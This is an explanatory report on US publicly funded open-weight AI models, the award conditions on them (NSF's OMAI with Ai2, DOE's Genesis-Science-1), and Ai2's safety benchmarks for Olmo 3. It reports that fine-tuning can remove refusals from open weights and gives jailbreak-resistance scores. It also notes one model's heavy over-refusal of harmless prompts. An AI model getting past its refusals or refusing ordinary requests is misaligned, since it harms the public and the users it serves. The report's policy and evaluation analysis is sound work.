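# Publicly funded American open-weight AI models and the safety conditions attached to them

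## Which open models does the US government help pay for?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers adjusted during training, anyone can download, run and modify. The best-known American AI companies mostly keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access. Since 2025 the federal government has put public resources into open-weight models, mainly to give scientists AI that they can inspect and adapt. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is paying for part of the work at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research nonprofit in Seattle. The Department of Energy (DOE) is developing a model with the company Arcee AI and has a looser partnership with another company, Reflection AI.

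Some developers release fully open models, which come with their training data, code and documentation as well as their weights. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* reported that the Abu Dhabi institute IFM released six such models in September 2026. IFM also released checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model at stages of its training. Ai2 does the same, and outsiders can trace its *Olmo 3* family of language models, from November 2025, back to their training data. Researchers who have only the final weights can test what a model does but have little hope of finding out which part of the training caused it. Ai2 says its open materials have let independent researchers find unintended behaviours and gaps in medical knowledge.

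The first reason to treat publishing a model's weights as a safety question is that it is permanent. A company that hosts a model can patch it, watch for abuse, close accounts or switch the model off, but it can do none of this to a copy on someone else's machine. The usual licences don't let the developer withdraw permission either. For example, Apache 2.0, the standard open-source licence OpenAI chose for its gpt-oss models, makes its copyright grant irrevocable.

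The second reason is that whoever holds the weights can remove the model's built-in refusals. Late in training, a developer teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, and this behavior is stored in the same parameters as everything else the model has learned. Anyone with those parameters can fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on examples in which it complies. The refusals then weaken or disappear, while most of the knowledge stays. The filters and account checks that a company runs around a hosted model are not included in the download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that a determined attacker could fine-tune the models past their refusals, and that OpenAI could not then revoke access. Meta gave its Muse Spark Open model extra safety training in October 2026 because others can modify open weights, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge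 China's AI dominance* (2026).

Fully open releases can make it unnecessary to remove a model's refusals. In November 2026 Ai2 published Olmicro, which Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes as a suite of five fully open base models. Base models have not yet gone through the later training in which developers normally teach refusals. A useful risk evaluation, meaning a test before release for capabilities that could help cause serious harm, therefore has to measure what a model can do without refusals.

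How much a single release matters depends on its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible. Olmicro's largest model has 2.7 billion parameters, so it probably adds negligible risk in a year when Meta published weights for a model with 816 billion. DOE and Arcee have planned a model far larger than Olmicro's, and nobody can judge its marginal risk from its size alone.

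### Money, computing time, data and staff

NSF supports these models with money, while DOE can provide time on its computers, scientific data, and the labour of laboratory staff who write tasks and check results. The form of support affects what an agency can ask for in return and how much of the arrangement becomes public.

Computing time is the form of support with the longest history. Researchers compete for time on DOE's supercomputers through a program called INCITE, and in 2023 some of that time went to training open-weight language models. The company Together and its academic and nonprofit partners trained the RedPajama-INCITE models, with about 3 and 7 billion parameters, on the Summit machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They began publishing the weights in May 2023 under Apache 2.0. The models were small even then, but later arrangements have worked the same way, with a public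 laboratory supplying a scarce resource and a private developer publishing the model.

The largest cash award on public record among the current projects is for the Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science, or OMAI. NSF announced in August 2025 that it would contribute $75 million and that the chip maker Nvidia would provide another $77 million. Ai2 leads the project, and research teams at the universities of Washington, New Hampshire and New Mexico and the University of Hawaii at Hilo also receive support. The project plans to build a fully open suite of large language models, based on scientific data and literature, that can handle several kinds of input, such as text and images. First uses include searching for new materials and predicting what proteins do. NSF's share comes from its Mid-Scale Research Infrastructure programme, which normally pays for shared facilities too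 big for a single research grant. The agency is therefore treating the models as a scientific instrument and applying its management rules for instruments to the award. Nvidia's $77 million may not be cash. Particle News' *Allen Institute for AI Launches $152M OMAI Project*, a weak source because it is an aggregator's summary, describes it as hardware and software support for a five-year project.

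It is harder to say which models OMAI has produced. After the award, Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, Olmicro a year later, and then Molmo 3. ENTER.CO's *Molmo 3, la IA que supera a Gemini y GPT-6* reported in December 2026 that Molmo 3 is a vision model in sizes of 4 and 8 billion parameters, and that its data and code are also public. Ai2's announcement of the series of releases that began with Olmicro mentioned neither NSF nor OMAI, so it doesn't show whether federal money paid for all, some or none of the work.

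DOE's main project is Genesis-Science-1 (GS1), part of the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI that began with an executive order in November 2025. DOE and Arcee AI announced the model in July 2026. On 7 August, DOE announced a wider initiative, Genesis Open Models, of which GS1 is to be the first product (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026). Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes a language model in the trillion-parameter class whose weights, technical report and demonstrations are due "later this year". According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), the company secures the computing power and trains, evaluates and releases the model. The national laboratories supply reviewed scientific material, define research tasks, design evaluations and validate results.

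Neither DOE nor Arcee has attached a dollar figure to this in its announcements. The public contribution that they describe is in kind, and it is valuable, since few companies could get simulation logs from supercomputing campaigns or have laboratory scientists grade a model's work. DOE also collects material from outside. On the programme's website the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) invites universities, companies and others to offer data and evaluations, which pass through five gates:

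- scientific fit
- rights and handling
- expert and evaluation readiness
- technical integration
- final programme selection

These gates control what goes into the model. The first contributors of post-training material had until 14 September to deliver it, which left about three and a half months to finish training, evaluate the model and release it within 2026. As of early December, neither partner appears to have announced the release.

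The Reflection AI partnership is the least definite of the three. MeriTalk's *DOE Taps Reflection AI for Genesis Mission* reported that Reflection said on 22 May 2026 it had signed a memorandum of understanding with DOE to provide what it called the foundational AI layer for the 17 national laboratories. Such a memorandum usually records intentions and commits no funds by itself. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* reported that Reflection supplies models that DOE can customise with its own data, and uses DOE's computing as the models go into Genesis research projects. No amount is public.

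Reflection has since published its first model, Beam. It has 501 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are used for each token (a word or piece of a word), according to Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026). The weights were published on 16 October 2026 on Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models, and FutureSearch's *Reflection AI forecast* gives the licence as Apache 2.0. Deutscher's *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (2026) covers the training run without mentioning DOE. The computing that Axios describes seems to be for running and adapting models inside the laboratories. Beam is therefore best treated as a privately funded model with a government customer until evidence of federal help with its training appears.

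| Project | Sponsor | Recipient | Amount | Form of support | Release status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMAI | NSF and Nvidia | Ai2, with four university teams | $75 million from NSF, $77 million from Nvidia | Money from NSF; reportedly hardware and software from Nvidia | Ai2 has published fully open models since the award; which of them OMAI paid for is unclear |
| GS1 | DOE | Arcee AI | No public figure | Data, research tasks, evaluations, laboratory staff | Planned for 2026; no release apparent |
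| Reflection partnership | DOE | Reflection AI | No public figure | Use of DOE computing | Beam weights public since 16 October; DOE's part in them, if any, is unclear |

### What the AI Action Plan asks of agencies

The policy behind much of this is the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. NSF presented OMAI as a way of carrying it out, and FedScoop's *NSF, NVIDIA partner to support development of open AI models for science* noted the same connection. The plan's short passage on open models, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces in an unofficial copy, begins with their practical benefits. Startups can build on them without depending on one supplier, businesses and governments with sensitive data can run them in-house, and academics need weights and training data for rigorous experiments. The plan then argues that open models could become global standards,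 so America should have leading ones "founded on American values". It leaves the decision whether to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer" and says the government should create a supportive environment.

Five recommended actions follow, and they are mostly about access to computing:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and NSF's pilot of a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) are to work with industry on a financial market for computing power, so that a startup or university need not sign a long contract with a cloud company.
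- The NAIRR pilot, which gives researchers computing and data, is to bring in more resources from technology companies.
- The government is to build a lasting operation for NAIRR after the pilot.
- OSTP is to publish a new research and development strategy.
- The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) is to convene stakeholders to help smaller businesses adopt open models.

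NTIA's task is a change of emphasis. The agency ran the public comment period on open-weight models under the Biden administration, according to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*.

No action on the list calls for an agency to pay a developer to train an open model, so OMAI goes further than the passage NSF cites for it. The researcher Nathan Lambert argued in *The White House's plan for open models*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, that the country also needed to invest in organisations whose purpose is to release strong open models.

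The passage does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "misuse", or any reference to testing. It also does not mention DOE or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. CAISI has tasks in several other sections of the plan. In one near the end, the White House asks it to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, in partnership with their developers. That request does not distinguish between open and closed models. The two passages together could suggest that the White House meant CAISI's testing to cover open models as well, but the plan does not connect that testing to federal support for them.

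The plan's biosecurity section recommends that every institution with federal research funding be required to use suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA that screen their orders and customers, with enforcement in place of voluntary attestation. The plan recommends no similar safety condition for institutions that want federal help to publish model weights, and it gives no reason for the difference.

### Where an obligation can come from

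There are four ways a developer could be required to test a model or withhold its weights. They differ in who can enforce the requirement and who can drop it.

A **statute** binds whomever the legislature names in it, and only the legislature can repeal it. The main federal AI statute for research agencies is the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. According to the House Science Committee's *AI Action Plan Hearing Charter* (2026), the act tasks OSTP with coordination and directs NSF to fund AI research and education and to set up a task force on NAIRR. These duties fall on agencies, but state legislatures have begun to write AI laws that apply directly to developers, whether or not those developers receive federal support.

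An **award term** binds a recipient because the recipient signed it, and the agency can usually withhold payment or end the award over a breach. Award terms are the natural place for a release condition on a publicly funded model, but they are also the hardest place for an outsider to check, because agencies announce awards and publish templates more readily than they publish signed agreements. The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) has posted a template for a Genesis Mission funding call, *Other Transaction Agreement for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026). An "other transaction" is an agreement outside the standard rules for grants and contracts, which leaves more of the terms open to negotiation. It is unclear whether GS1 falls under this template. A project's signed agreement may therefore contain a safety condition even if its public documents do not.

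**Agency policy** consists of the rules an agency applies across its own work. NSF, for example, requires a Project Execution Plan, a detailed management plan, for large infrastructure awards. DOE reviews laboratory material for release before Arcee can use it in GS1. An agency can change such rules without going to Congress, and they generally bind an outside developer only once the agency writes them into an award. In the Action Plan, the White House tells agencies what to do, but the plan places no duty on Ai2 or Arcee.

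The remaining route is **voluntary practice**, the safety work a developer does without being asked. Meta applied release criteria from its own safety framework to Muse Spark Open. Reflection put Beam through red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and said before the release that it would publish the safety results in a technical report alongside the weights. Deutscher reported that Reflection also shipped tools with Beam that measure how customisation changes its guardrails. Such work can be as thorough as anything a funder would demand, but the developer alone decides when it is enough and can stop doing it before the next model.

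## What does the National Science Foundation require of Ai2 before it releases a model?

No public NSF document requires Ai2 to test a model for dangerous capabilities, or to wait for the agency's approval, before it publishes the weights. NSF asks Ai2 for roughly what it asks of a team it funds to build an X-ray laser: a management plan, regular reports, a summary of computer security and a reserve for foreseeable problems. Stricter terms could exist in Ai2's proposal, its Project Execution Plan or the conditions NSF wrote for this award alone, but neither organisation appears to have published any of these.

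### The award and its money

NSF supports OMAI through a cooperative agreement, a federal award under which the agency stays substantially involved in the work, unlike an ordinary grant. NSF's *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science*, the public record for award 2413244, lists an estimated total of $75 million and a term from 15 August 2025 to 31 July 2030. By June 2026 NSF had obligated, or legally committed, $18,113,644, about 24 percent of the total. HigherGov's *Open multimodal AI infrastructure to accelerate science*, an entry in a commercial database of federal awards, lists the same sum, to within a dollar, as of November 2025. NSF therefore seems to have committed nothing more over the winter and spring, and it had yet to commit almost $57 million.

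OMAI is a big award for its programme. In *Mid-scale Research Infrastructure-2 (Mid-scale RI-2)* (2023), the solicitation (call for proposals) that Ai2 answered, NSF expected to spend $150 million to $200 million on two to five projects. OMAI alone accounts for between three-eighths and half of that.

NSF also has a second record, *Governing Cooperative Agreement* (award 2544856), valued at $1. It lists the same recipient, lead scientist and dates as the main award. The title suggests an umbrella agreement that sets the general terms, while award 2413244 provides the funding. If NSF has put a condition on releases, this agreement is one of the likelier places for it, but the public entry includes no abstract or terms.

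Nvidia's $77 million appears to be outside the NSF award. NSF limited projects in this competition to a total cost under $100 million and prohibited voluntary cost sharing, in which an applicant promises money the agency has not requested. NSF's and Nvidia's contributions total $152 million, and HigherGov lists no non-federal money in the award. Nvidia and Ai2 therefore probably have a separate agreement, which is not public.

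In *NVIDIA, National Science Foundation Support Ai2 Development of Open AI Models*, a post on Nvidia's blog, Wells writes that the company supplies HGX B300 systems, which are servers built around its Blackwell Ultra chips, and its AI Enterprise software. The post is better evidence than the aggregator's summary, but Wells does not say how the $77 million is divided or whether any of it is cash. Ai2 (2025) announced that Supermicro would supply hardware platforms and Cirrascale Cloud Services would manage the new equipment.

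None of these announcements mentions a condition from Nvidia on what Ai2 may publish or when. Nvidia does have leverage. Noah Smith, the Ai2 scientist who leads OMAI, says in Wells's post that "we can't build the models without compute". But there is no sign that Nvidia has used this leverage to influence a release, and it probably benefits commercially from releases, since people need chips to run open models.

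### Openness, reporting and security

Two further documents set out how a recipient must run a project of this size. NSF's *Research Infrastructure Guide* (2025) is a handbook for large scientific facilities. This edition is a final draft from April 2025, and Ai2 prepared its proposal under the 2021 edition. NSF's *Cooperative Agreement Modifications and Supplemental Financial & Administrative Terms and Conditions* (2026) contains extra terms for mid-scale projects. NSF can make a section of the Guide binding by citing it in those terms or in the award notice.

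| Document | Openness | Reporting | Security | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract of award 2413244 (NSF) | Open models and open-source interfaces, in the long term at low or no cost | None | None | None |
| Governing agreement 2544856 (NSF) | No public text | No public text | No public text | No public text |
| Solicitation NSF 23-570 (NSF) | A strategy for giving researchers access | Annual, final and public outcomes reports | None | A plan for foreseeable risks |
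| Research Infrastructure Guide, 2025 draft (NSF) | Data management plan | Reporting and review plans | Information assurance plan | Risk and contingency plans |
| Mid-scale terms, July 2026 (NSF) | Software that Ai2 must be able to hand over if NSF directs it to | Financial reports for each part of the work | Written summary within 90 days of the start | Rules on contingency money |
| Announcements (NSF, Wells, Ai2) | Fully open models, with data and code | None | None | None |

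NSF did not require applicants to the competition to release open weights. It issued the solicitation in March 2023, more than two years before the AI Action Plan, for a programme that had already funded an airborne radar and an array of ocean sensors. Applicants had to explain how researchers would get access to whatever they built, and a model behind a login page could have met that requirement. Ai2 seems to have promised open models on its own initiative. That promise probably still binds it, because NSF treats the proposal cited in an award notice as part of the award, along with the budget and the conditions.

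The abstract's closest thing to a testing requirement is its emphasis on "open and evolving evaluations", which it lists with reproducibility, open data and scientific use cases. The phrase most likely means public benchmarks of how well the models do scientific work, and the surrounding text does not mention dangerous capabilities.

The commitment to openness could even make it harder for Ai2 to hold a model back. NSF's *Cooperative Agreement Financial & Administrative Terms and Conditions (CA-FATC)* (2024), an earlier edition of the general terms for cooperative agreements, has articles on prior approval and on changes in a project's objectives or scope. If Ai2 finished a model, found that it gave real help with making a pathogen, and decided to keep the weights private, it might need NSF's consent, because it agreed to deliver open models. NSF would have good reason to agree, but Ai2 would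 have to justify withholding the model, although nothing public obliges it to justify releasing one.

Ai2 must send NSF an annual report at least 90 days before each budget period ends. Within 120 days after the award ends, it must also submit a final report and a short account for the public, which NSF posts unedited. For OMAI, that public account would be due in late November 2030. The reports cover accomplishments, participants, publications and products. NSF does not require any of them to include the results of a risk evaluation, though the programme officer, the NSF scientist who oversees the award, could request them.

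One of the publicity rules may help outsiders work out which models the award paid for. Ai2 must acknowledge NSF's support, with the award number, in any publication or web page about material developed under the project. The Olmicro announcement has no such acknowledgement, which is weak evidence that the releases in that series fall outside the award. The acknowledgement may appear in a technical paper instead, or Ai2 may have left it out. Which models the award covers also matters for safety, because a release condition in the award would probably apply only to models that Ai2 develops under it.

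The security terms protect the project's own computers. Under the 2026 edition, a recipient must describe its safeguards, security training, risk assessment and plan for notifying people after a breach. NSF uses this summary as the basis for a discussion, but the terms include no step for approving or rejecting it. Good security could stop an intruder from tampering with the training data, which matters for a model that scientists will rely on. It doesn't stop someone who downloads the finished model from fine-tuning it to give harmful help.

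The 2026 terms may not apply to OMAI yet. According to NSF's list of award conditions, the general terms of May 2025 were in force when the project began. The 2026 terms apply to an existing award when NSF amends the award's funding on or after 31 July 2026, so they will apply to OMAI once NSF commits more of the remaining money, if it has not already done so.

### What NSF means by "risk"

NSF told applicants in its solicitation that their Project Execution Plans should demonstrate "the identification and mitigation of foreseeable risks". Misuse of an open-weight model is foreseeable, so a reader might conclude that NSF already required Ai2 to plan for it. If so, NSF would have examined how Ai2 intended to limit misuse and accepted the answer, because it had to agree with Ai2 on a viable plan before making the award.

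That reading is unlikely because NSF goes straight on to the management of scope, schedule and budget, and then to contingency, which is money set aside for extra costs. Under the 2026 terms, contingency covers events that nobody can predict exactly when drawing up the budget but that will probably add to the project's costs. It excludes major changes of scope, unforeseen risks and extraordinary events. A recipient draws on it after a known risk has occurred, and must have records of what the problem cost.

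A risk in this sense is something that increases the project's spending or delays it. If Ai2's new servers arrive three months late and it has to rent computing power in the meantime, that is a known risk with a price, and contingency money could cover it. But if someone uses an OMAI model to write malware a year after its release, the harm falls on the victims and the project's budget does not change, so a contingency estimate would not include it.

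The best evidence is NSF's *Mid-scale Research Infrastructure Track 2*, a chapter of the agency's budget request for fiscal year 2025, because there NSF lists the risks that it weighs when it chooses projects:

- technical difficulty
- cost
- problems with partners
- events outside the recipient's control
- committing so much future money that the next competition slips

Outside experts in project management judge how each team plans to handle its technical risks. NSF says it does not want a portfolio made up only of "safe" (technically easy) projects, since these might bring fewer dramatic advances.

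The Guide follows the same pattern. One of the ten components in its outline for a Project Execution Plan combines risk with contingency. Another combines safety with environmental protection and occupational health, so it is about accidents to workers and damage to the surroundings. The "information assurance" section is the renamed cybersecurity section. None of the ten titles refers to misuse of the finished product. The text under them could still mention misuse, but a notice about the revision in the Federal Register (2025) also describes the material on risk as guidance on project management.

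NSF does have rules on misuse. Some of the life-sciences work it funds falls under a federal policy on "dual use research of concern", meaning research whose results could be used for harm as well as good. Center for Cellular Construction's *Dual Use Research of Concern* reproduces an older passage from NSF's award guide in which the agency commits to "minimizing the risk of misuse" of life-sciences research. The 2024 terms for cooperative agreements also include an article on this policy. OMAI's abstract mentions protein function prediction but no laboratory work with pathogens, so the policy probably does not apply to the project.

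In NSF's infrastructure documents, "risk" almost certainly means a threat to the project, so Ai2's plan would cover misuse only if Ai2 or a programme officer chose to add it. They could have done so, because NSF tailors its oversight to each mid-scale project and expects the plan to change as the work goes on. NSF has published a blank template for the plan. Ai2's completed version would show whether anyone added misuse.

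### Could NSF hold back a release?

NSF had the most control before it made the award. In this programme, outside reviewers read a preliminary proposal and then a full one. NSF then visits a smaller group of applicants, calls some of them in to defend their execution plans, and analyses their costs. The National Science Board, which governs NSF, must authorise the awards. NSF could have made a safety evaluation a condition of going forward at any of these stages.

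Since August 2025 NSF has had to rely on ordinary oversight. A programme officer and a grants officer supervise each mid-scale award, and they can call meetings, visit the site and hold periodic reviews. The grants officer must approve any contract above $250,000 that was not in the approved budget. If a required report is late, NSF delays processing the next instalment of funding. It can also suspend or terminate an award. The solicitation includes advisory board members among the people applicants should list, so OMAI may have a board, but nothing public gives such a board a say over releases.

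Milestones are a more promising tool. The Guide's outline for an execution plan includes key performance parameters and quality acceptance criteria, the standards that finished work has to meet. For a telescope, one such standard might be image sharpness. For OMAI, NSF and Ai2 could have agreed on a benchmark score or, just as easily, on a risk evaluation that Ai2 would complete for each model. That requirement would fit into NSF's existing paperwork without a new type of clause.

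Most of these tools work slowly compared with a release. Ai2 can upload weights on any day, and delaying a payment afterwards would not undo the release. NSF also cannot offer renewal as an incentive, at least within this programme, because the solicitation excludes continuing projects that the programme has already funded. To stop a release, NSF would need a hold point, a clause that bars the recipient from going ahead until the agency has acted.

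NSF's standard terms for mid-scale projects contain no clause that makes a recipient wait to publish model weights until NSF confirms that it has received the evaluation results. Such a clause could work like rules NSF already has for other purposes. Under the 2026 terms, a recipient must not begin any activity that may fall under federal environmental law until a grants officer has confirmed in writing that NSF has met its own legal obligations. If a project uncovers cultural or historic materials, construction must stop immediately and the recipient must tell NSF within 48 hours.

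The terms specific to OMAI might include requirements for releasing a model. In the solicitation, NSF listed these "programmatic" terms as still to be determined and left them to the programme officer. Such terms can be substantial, and recipients can publish them. iDigBio, a national project to digitise museum specimens, has posted its agreement with NSF, including the programmatic terms. If Ai2 did the same, outsiders could check whether NSF set any release requirements.

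It is also possible that nobody at NSF considered the question. Nine months before the OMAI award, Fera (2024) reported in *NSF Will Improve Mid-scale-RI Award Oversight* that NSF was clarifying its monitoring and reporting expectations for mid-scale recipients after an audit by its inspector general. An agency still working out basic oversight for these projects may not have written special rules for its first large language models.

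### Conditions that NSF did attach in 2025 and 2026

NSF has added conditions readily on other subjects, above all on research security, which in this context means guarding against undisclosed foreign influence on researchers. On 10 July 2025, five weeks before OMAI began, it updated its policies. NSF's *Mid-scale Research Infrastructure-2 (Mid-scale RI-2)*, the web page of the programme that funds OMAI, lists the changes:

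- required training in research security
- a yearly certification about "malign foreign talent recruitment" programmes, through which some governments recruit researchers abroad
- a prohibition on Confucius Institutes, the language and culture centres that the Chinese government has supported on campuses
- a new timetable for reporting foreign funding

These rules concern who does the research and who pays the researchers. They fit awkwardly with a project that makes its results public, because a scientist may have to disclose ties to a foreign government whose laboratories can download the finished model. The rules can still expose conflicts of interest and protect work before publication, but they don't affect what a model can do after its release.

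The difference exists partly because Congress called for many of these rules. NSF's *Grant General Conditions (GC-1)* (2026), which covers ordinary grants and not cooperative agreements, ties the talent-programme certification, the foreign financial reports and the security training to the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Congress also called for the rule that iron, steel and manufactured products in a mid-scale project must come from the United States unless the recipient gets a waiver. No comparable federal statute requires NSF to ask for safety tests of AI models.

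NSF now requires every new mid-scale proposal to include a cyberinfrastructure plan describing how the project will manage its computing over its whole life. This rule did not apply to OMAI, whose full proposal dates from 2023, before the rule was introduced. NSF also has a separate programme on the security of open-source software, but Ai2's funding did not come through it.

The agency enforces these conditions during an award. *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026) reports that NSF suspended 18 grants to researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, in April 2026, on the stated ground that they had not sufficiently disclosed foreign funding. Ross, writing for Grant Witness, which tracks disrupted federal grants, regards such suspensions as a new way of disrupting research. The case gives scientists reason to be wary of broad conditions that an agency can invoke at will. A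 condition on model releases would need a clear test for what counts as a breach.

NSF could add a requirement for risk evaluations of open-weight models without waiting for the next edition of its general award guide. It deferred that edition after Executive Order 14332, on the oversight of federal grantmaking, and instead issued *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2026), a notice that overrides the 2024 guide for new grants and cooperative agreements. A similar notice could add the requirement to future awards. For OMAI, the simplest opportunity is the next funding amendment, when Ai2 would have to accept the new terms to receive the money.

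## What safety checks does Ai2 choose to make?

NSF doesn't publicly require safety tests, so Ai2 decides for itself how to check the models it builds under OMAI. Ai2 trained its main language model, Olmo 3, to refuse harmful requests, ran ten safety benchmarks on it and published the scores, including some poor ones. Nearly all of these benchmarks measure how the unaltered model behaves. Only one, a multiple-choice test, measures its knowledge of dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking. The safety appendix to Ai2's technical report includes no test of the model after someone has removed its refusals.

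### The models credited to OMAI

Ai2's project web page, *NSF OMAI*, gives some indication of which models belong to the award. By spring 2026 it listed eight releases, including Olmo 3. One of them, a training method called BAR, is dated July 2025, the month before the award began, so a listing doesn't prove that federal money paid for the work. In May, Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) more specifically identified Molmo 2, MolmoPoint and Olmo Hybrid as results of research that OMAI supported.

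Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. OMAI's newer B300 servers came into use only in May 2026 and did not train the model, though OMAI may have paid people who worked on it. Olmicro's announcement doesn't acknowledge NSF, but Ai2 gives the model's training times for B300 servers, which suggests that Ai2 may have trained it on OMAI's cluster.

| Release | Date | Parameters | Published with the weights | Link to OMAI |
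|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | 7 and 32 billion | Training data, code, checkpoints, logs | On the project page |
| Molmo 2 (images and video) | December 2025 | Includes an 8-billion model | Nine datasets, training code | Named as a result of OMAI |
| Olmo Hybrid | March 2026 | 7 billion | Described as fully open | Named as a result of OMAI |
| Olmicro | November 2026 | 275 million to 2.7 billion | Training data, code, 1,707 checkpoints | Not credited; B300 servers |
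| DR Tulu 2 (research agent) | December 2026 | 4 billion | Training code and simulated search environments | Unclear; its predecessor is on the project page |
| Molmo 3 (images) | December 2026 | 4 and 8 billion | Training data, code | Unclear |

Ai2 released all the Olmo 3 models under Apache 2.0, and it calls Molmo 2's licence permissive. Neither OMAI page lists a licence for Olmo Hybrid. The project page also includes Bolmo, a version of Olmo 3 that reads text byte by byte, and SERA, a coding agent. Ai2 calls the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think its flagship, so the tests of that model are the best guide to Ai2's safety practice.

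### How Olmo 3 learns to refuse

During post-training, Ai2 teaches its models to refuse some requests. The training examples for Olmo 3 included three safety datasets, CoCoNot, WildGuard and WildJailbreak. After filtering, Ai2 kept about 90,000 prompts from the three, roughly 3 percent of the 2.8 million in its table of filtered datasets. The largest, WildJailbreak, is named after jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into answering a request it would normally refuse. Ai2 also removed exchanges tagged as unsafe from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots.

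The safety examples don't appear to have made the model worse at other things. In one development experiment, Ai2 left them out of preference tuning, which trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones, and the average score on nine tests of other abilities fell from 54.3 to 51.0. Ai2 warns that such results are hard to interpret, and leaving out some other kinds of prompt lowered the average further.

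Later training can also undo some of a model's refusals. The 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, which answers directly without writing out its reasoning, refused 83.5 percent of the disguised harmful requests in one benchmark after its first post-training stage. It refused 51.5 percent after preference tuning, and the final model refused 60.5 percent. Over the same period, the share of harmless requests it answered rose from 86.9 to 98.8 percent, so the model became more useful but less resistant to jailbreaks.

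### The scores

Ai2 used six of the benchmarks while developing the models and held back four (StrongReject, ToxiGen, BBQ and WMDP) until the end. This is good practice because tuning a model against a test can raise the score without making the model safer in general. Each score below is the average of three runs, and a higher number means safer or more accurate behaviour. WildJailbreak has two rows because Ai2 scored its harmful and harmless prompts separately.

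| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Olmo 3 Think 32B | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B | K2-V2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Avoid harmful answers to 320 requests | 73.5 | 89.7 | 67.3 | 99.7 |
| DoAnythingNow | Refuse 300 requests that use a famous jailbreak | 20.2 | 54.7 | 59.0 | 100.0 |
| JailbreakTrigger | Refuse 400 requests that use 13 jailbreak methods | 73.3 | 86.4 | 60.7 | 91.4 |
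| WildJailbreak, harmful | Refuse 2,000 disguised harmful requests | 25.6 | 71.7 | 12.6 | 99.6 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless | Answer 250 harmless requests that resemble attacks | 99.7 | 92.3 | 100.0 | 5.7 |
| WildGuard-Test | Respond safely to 749 adversarial prompts | 89.4 | 96.9 | 81.3 | 99.3 |
| XSTest | Tell 200 unsafe requests from 250 safe lookalikes | 93.9 | 91.8 | 89.6 | 87.9 |
| StrongReject | Resist 2,294 prompts, most of them jailbreaks | 80.8 | 90.5 | 79.3 | 90.7 |
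| ToxiGen | Avoid adding to lists of toxic remarks | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| BBQ | Answer questions without relying on stereotypes | 88.2 | 85.5 | 89.7 | 89.7 |
| WMDP | Get dangerous-knowledge questions wrong | 34.8 | 32.7 | 24.0 | 35.6 |

Ai2 also compared the flagship with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 and with a Qwen model that handles images. The results for K2-V2, another fully open model, show why the harmless prompts are needed. It has the best refusal scores in the table, but it also refused about 94 percent of the harmless requests that resembled attacks, which would make it irritating to use.

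Ai2 released the original Olmo 3 Think on 20 November 2025 and announced version 3.1 on 12 December. The original failed to refuse about three-quarters of the disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak, and version 3.1 failed to refuse 28 percent. Ai2 presents this improvement as the result of longer reinforcement learning, not as a safety fix. It lists both versions among its published models. The appendix sets no minimum benchmark score for release.

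The results depend on the language of the request. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), published separately from Ai2's report, tested six families of open models on HarmBench in English, in translation, and in versions adapted to local cultures. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct gave harmful answers to 0.2 percent of the English prompts, 13.7 percent of the translated ones and 11.9 percent of the adapted ones. It also refused 4.6 percent of harmless requests. Ai2's own HarmBench result for this model is equivalent to a 4 percent failure rate, so the two tests evidently differ in their prompts or their scoring. The comparison between languages is more informative because it comes from a single test.

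Ai2 designed Olmo 3 mainly for English and removed training answers that contained many Chinese characters to keep the model in English, so its refusals probably transfer only partly to other languages. Some of the other models in the comparison held up much better outside English, which the paper attributes more to how developers trained them than to their size. English-only safety scores are therefore too optimistic for a model that anyone in the world can download.

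### Tests that are missing

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is the only benchmark in Ai2's set that directly measures hazardous knowledge. It consists of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and Ai2 used 734 of them, a fifth of the total. Ai2 reports the error rate, so Olmo 3.1 Think's score of 32.7 means it answered about 67 percent correctly, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

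The score is hard to use as a risk measure. It combines three fields into one number, and over half of the questions in the full benchmark are about cybersecurity, so the total could hide a model's strength in biology. Ai2 also counts an answer as correct only if the model states it clearly in the requested format, so a refusal or a formatting mistake probably makes the model look safer, just as ignorance does. Someone who fine-tuned away the refusals might get more correct answers than Ai2 did. The flagship's error rate also fell from 40.2 after the first stage of post-training to 32.7 at the end, while the model got better at refusing, as one would expect if it were becoming both more capable and more cautious.

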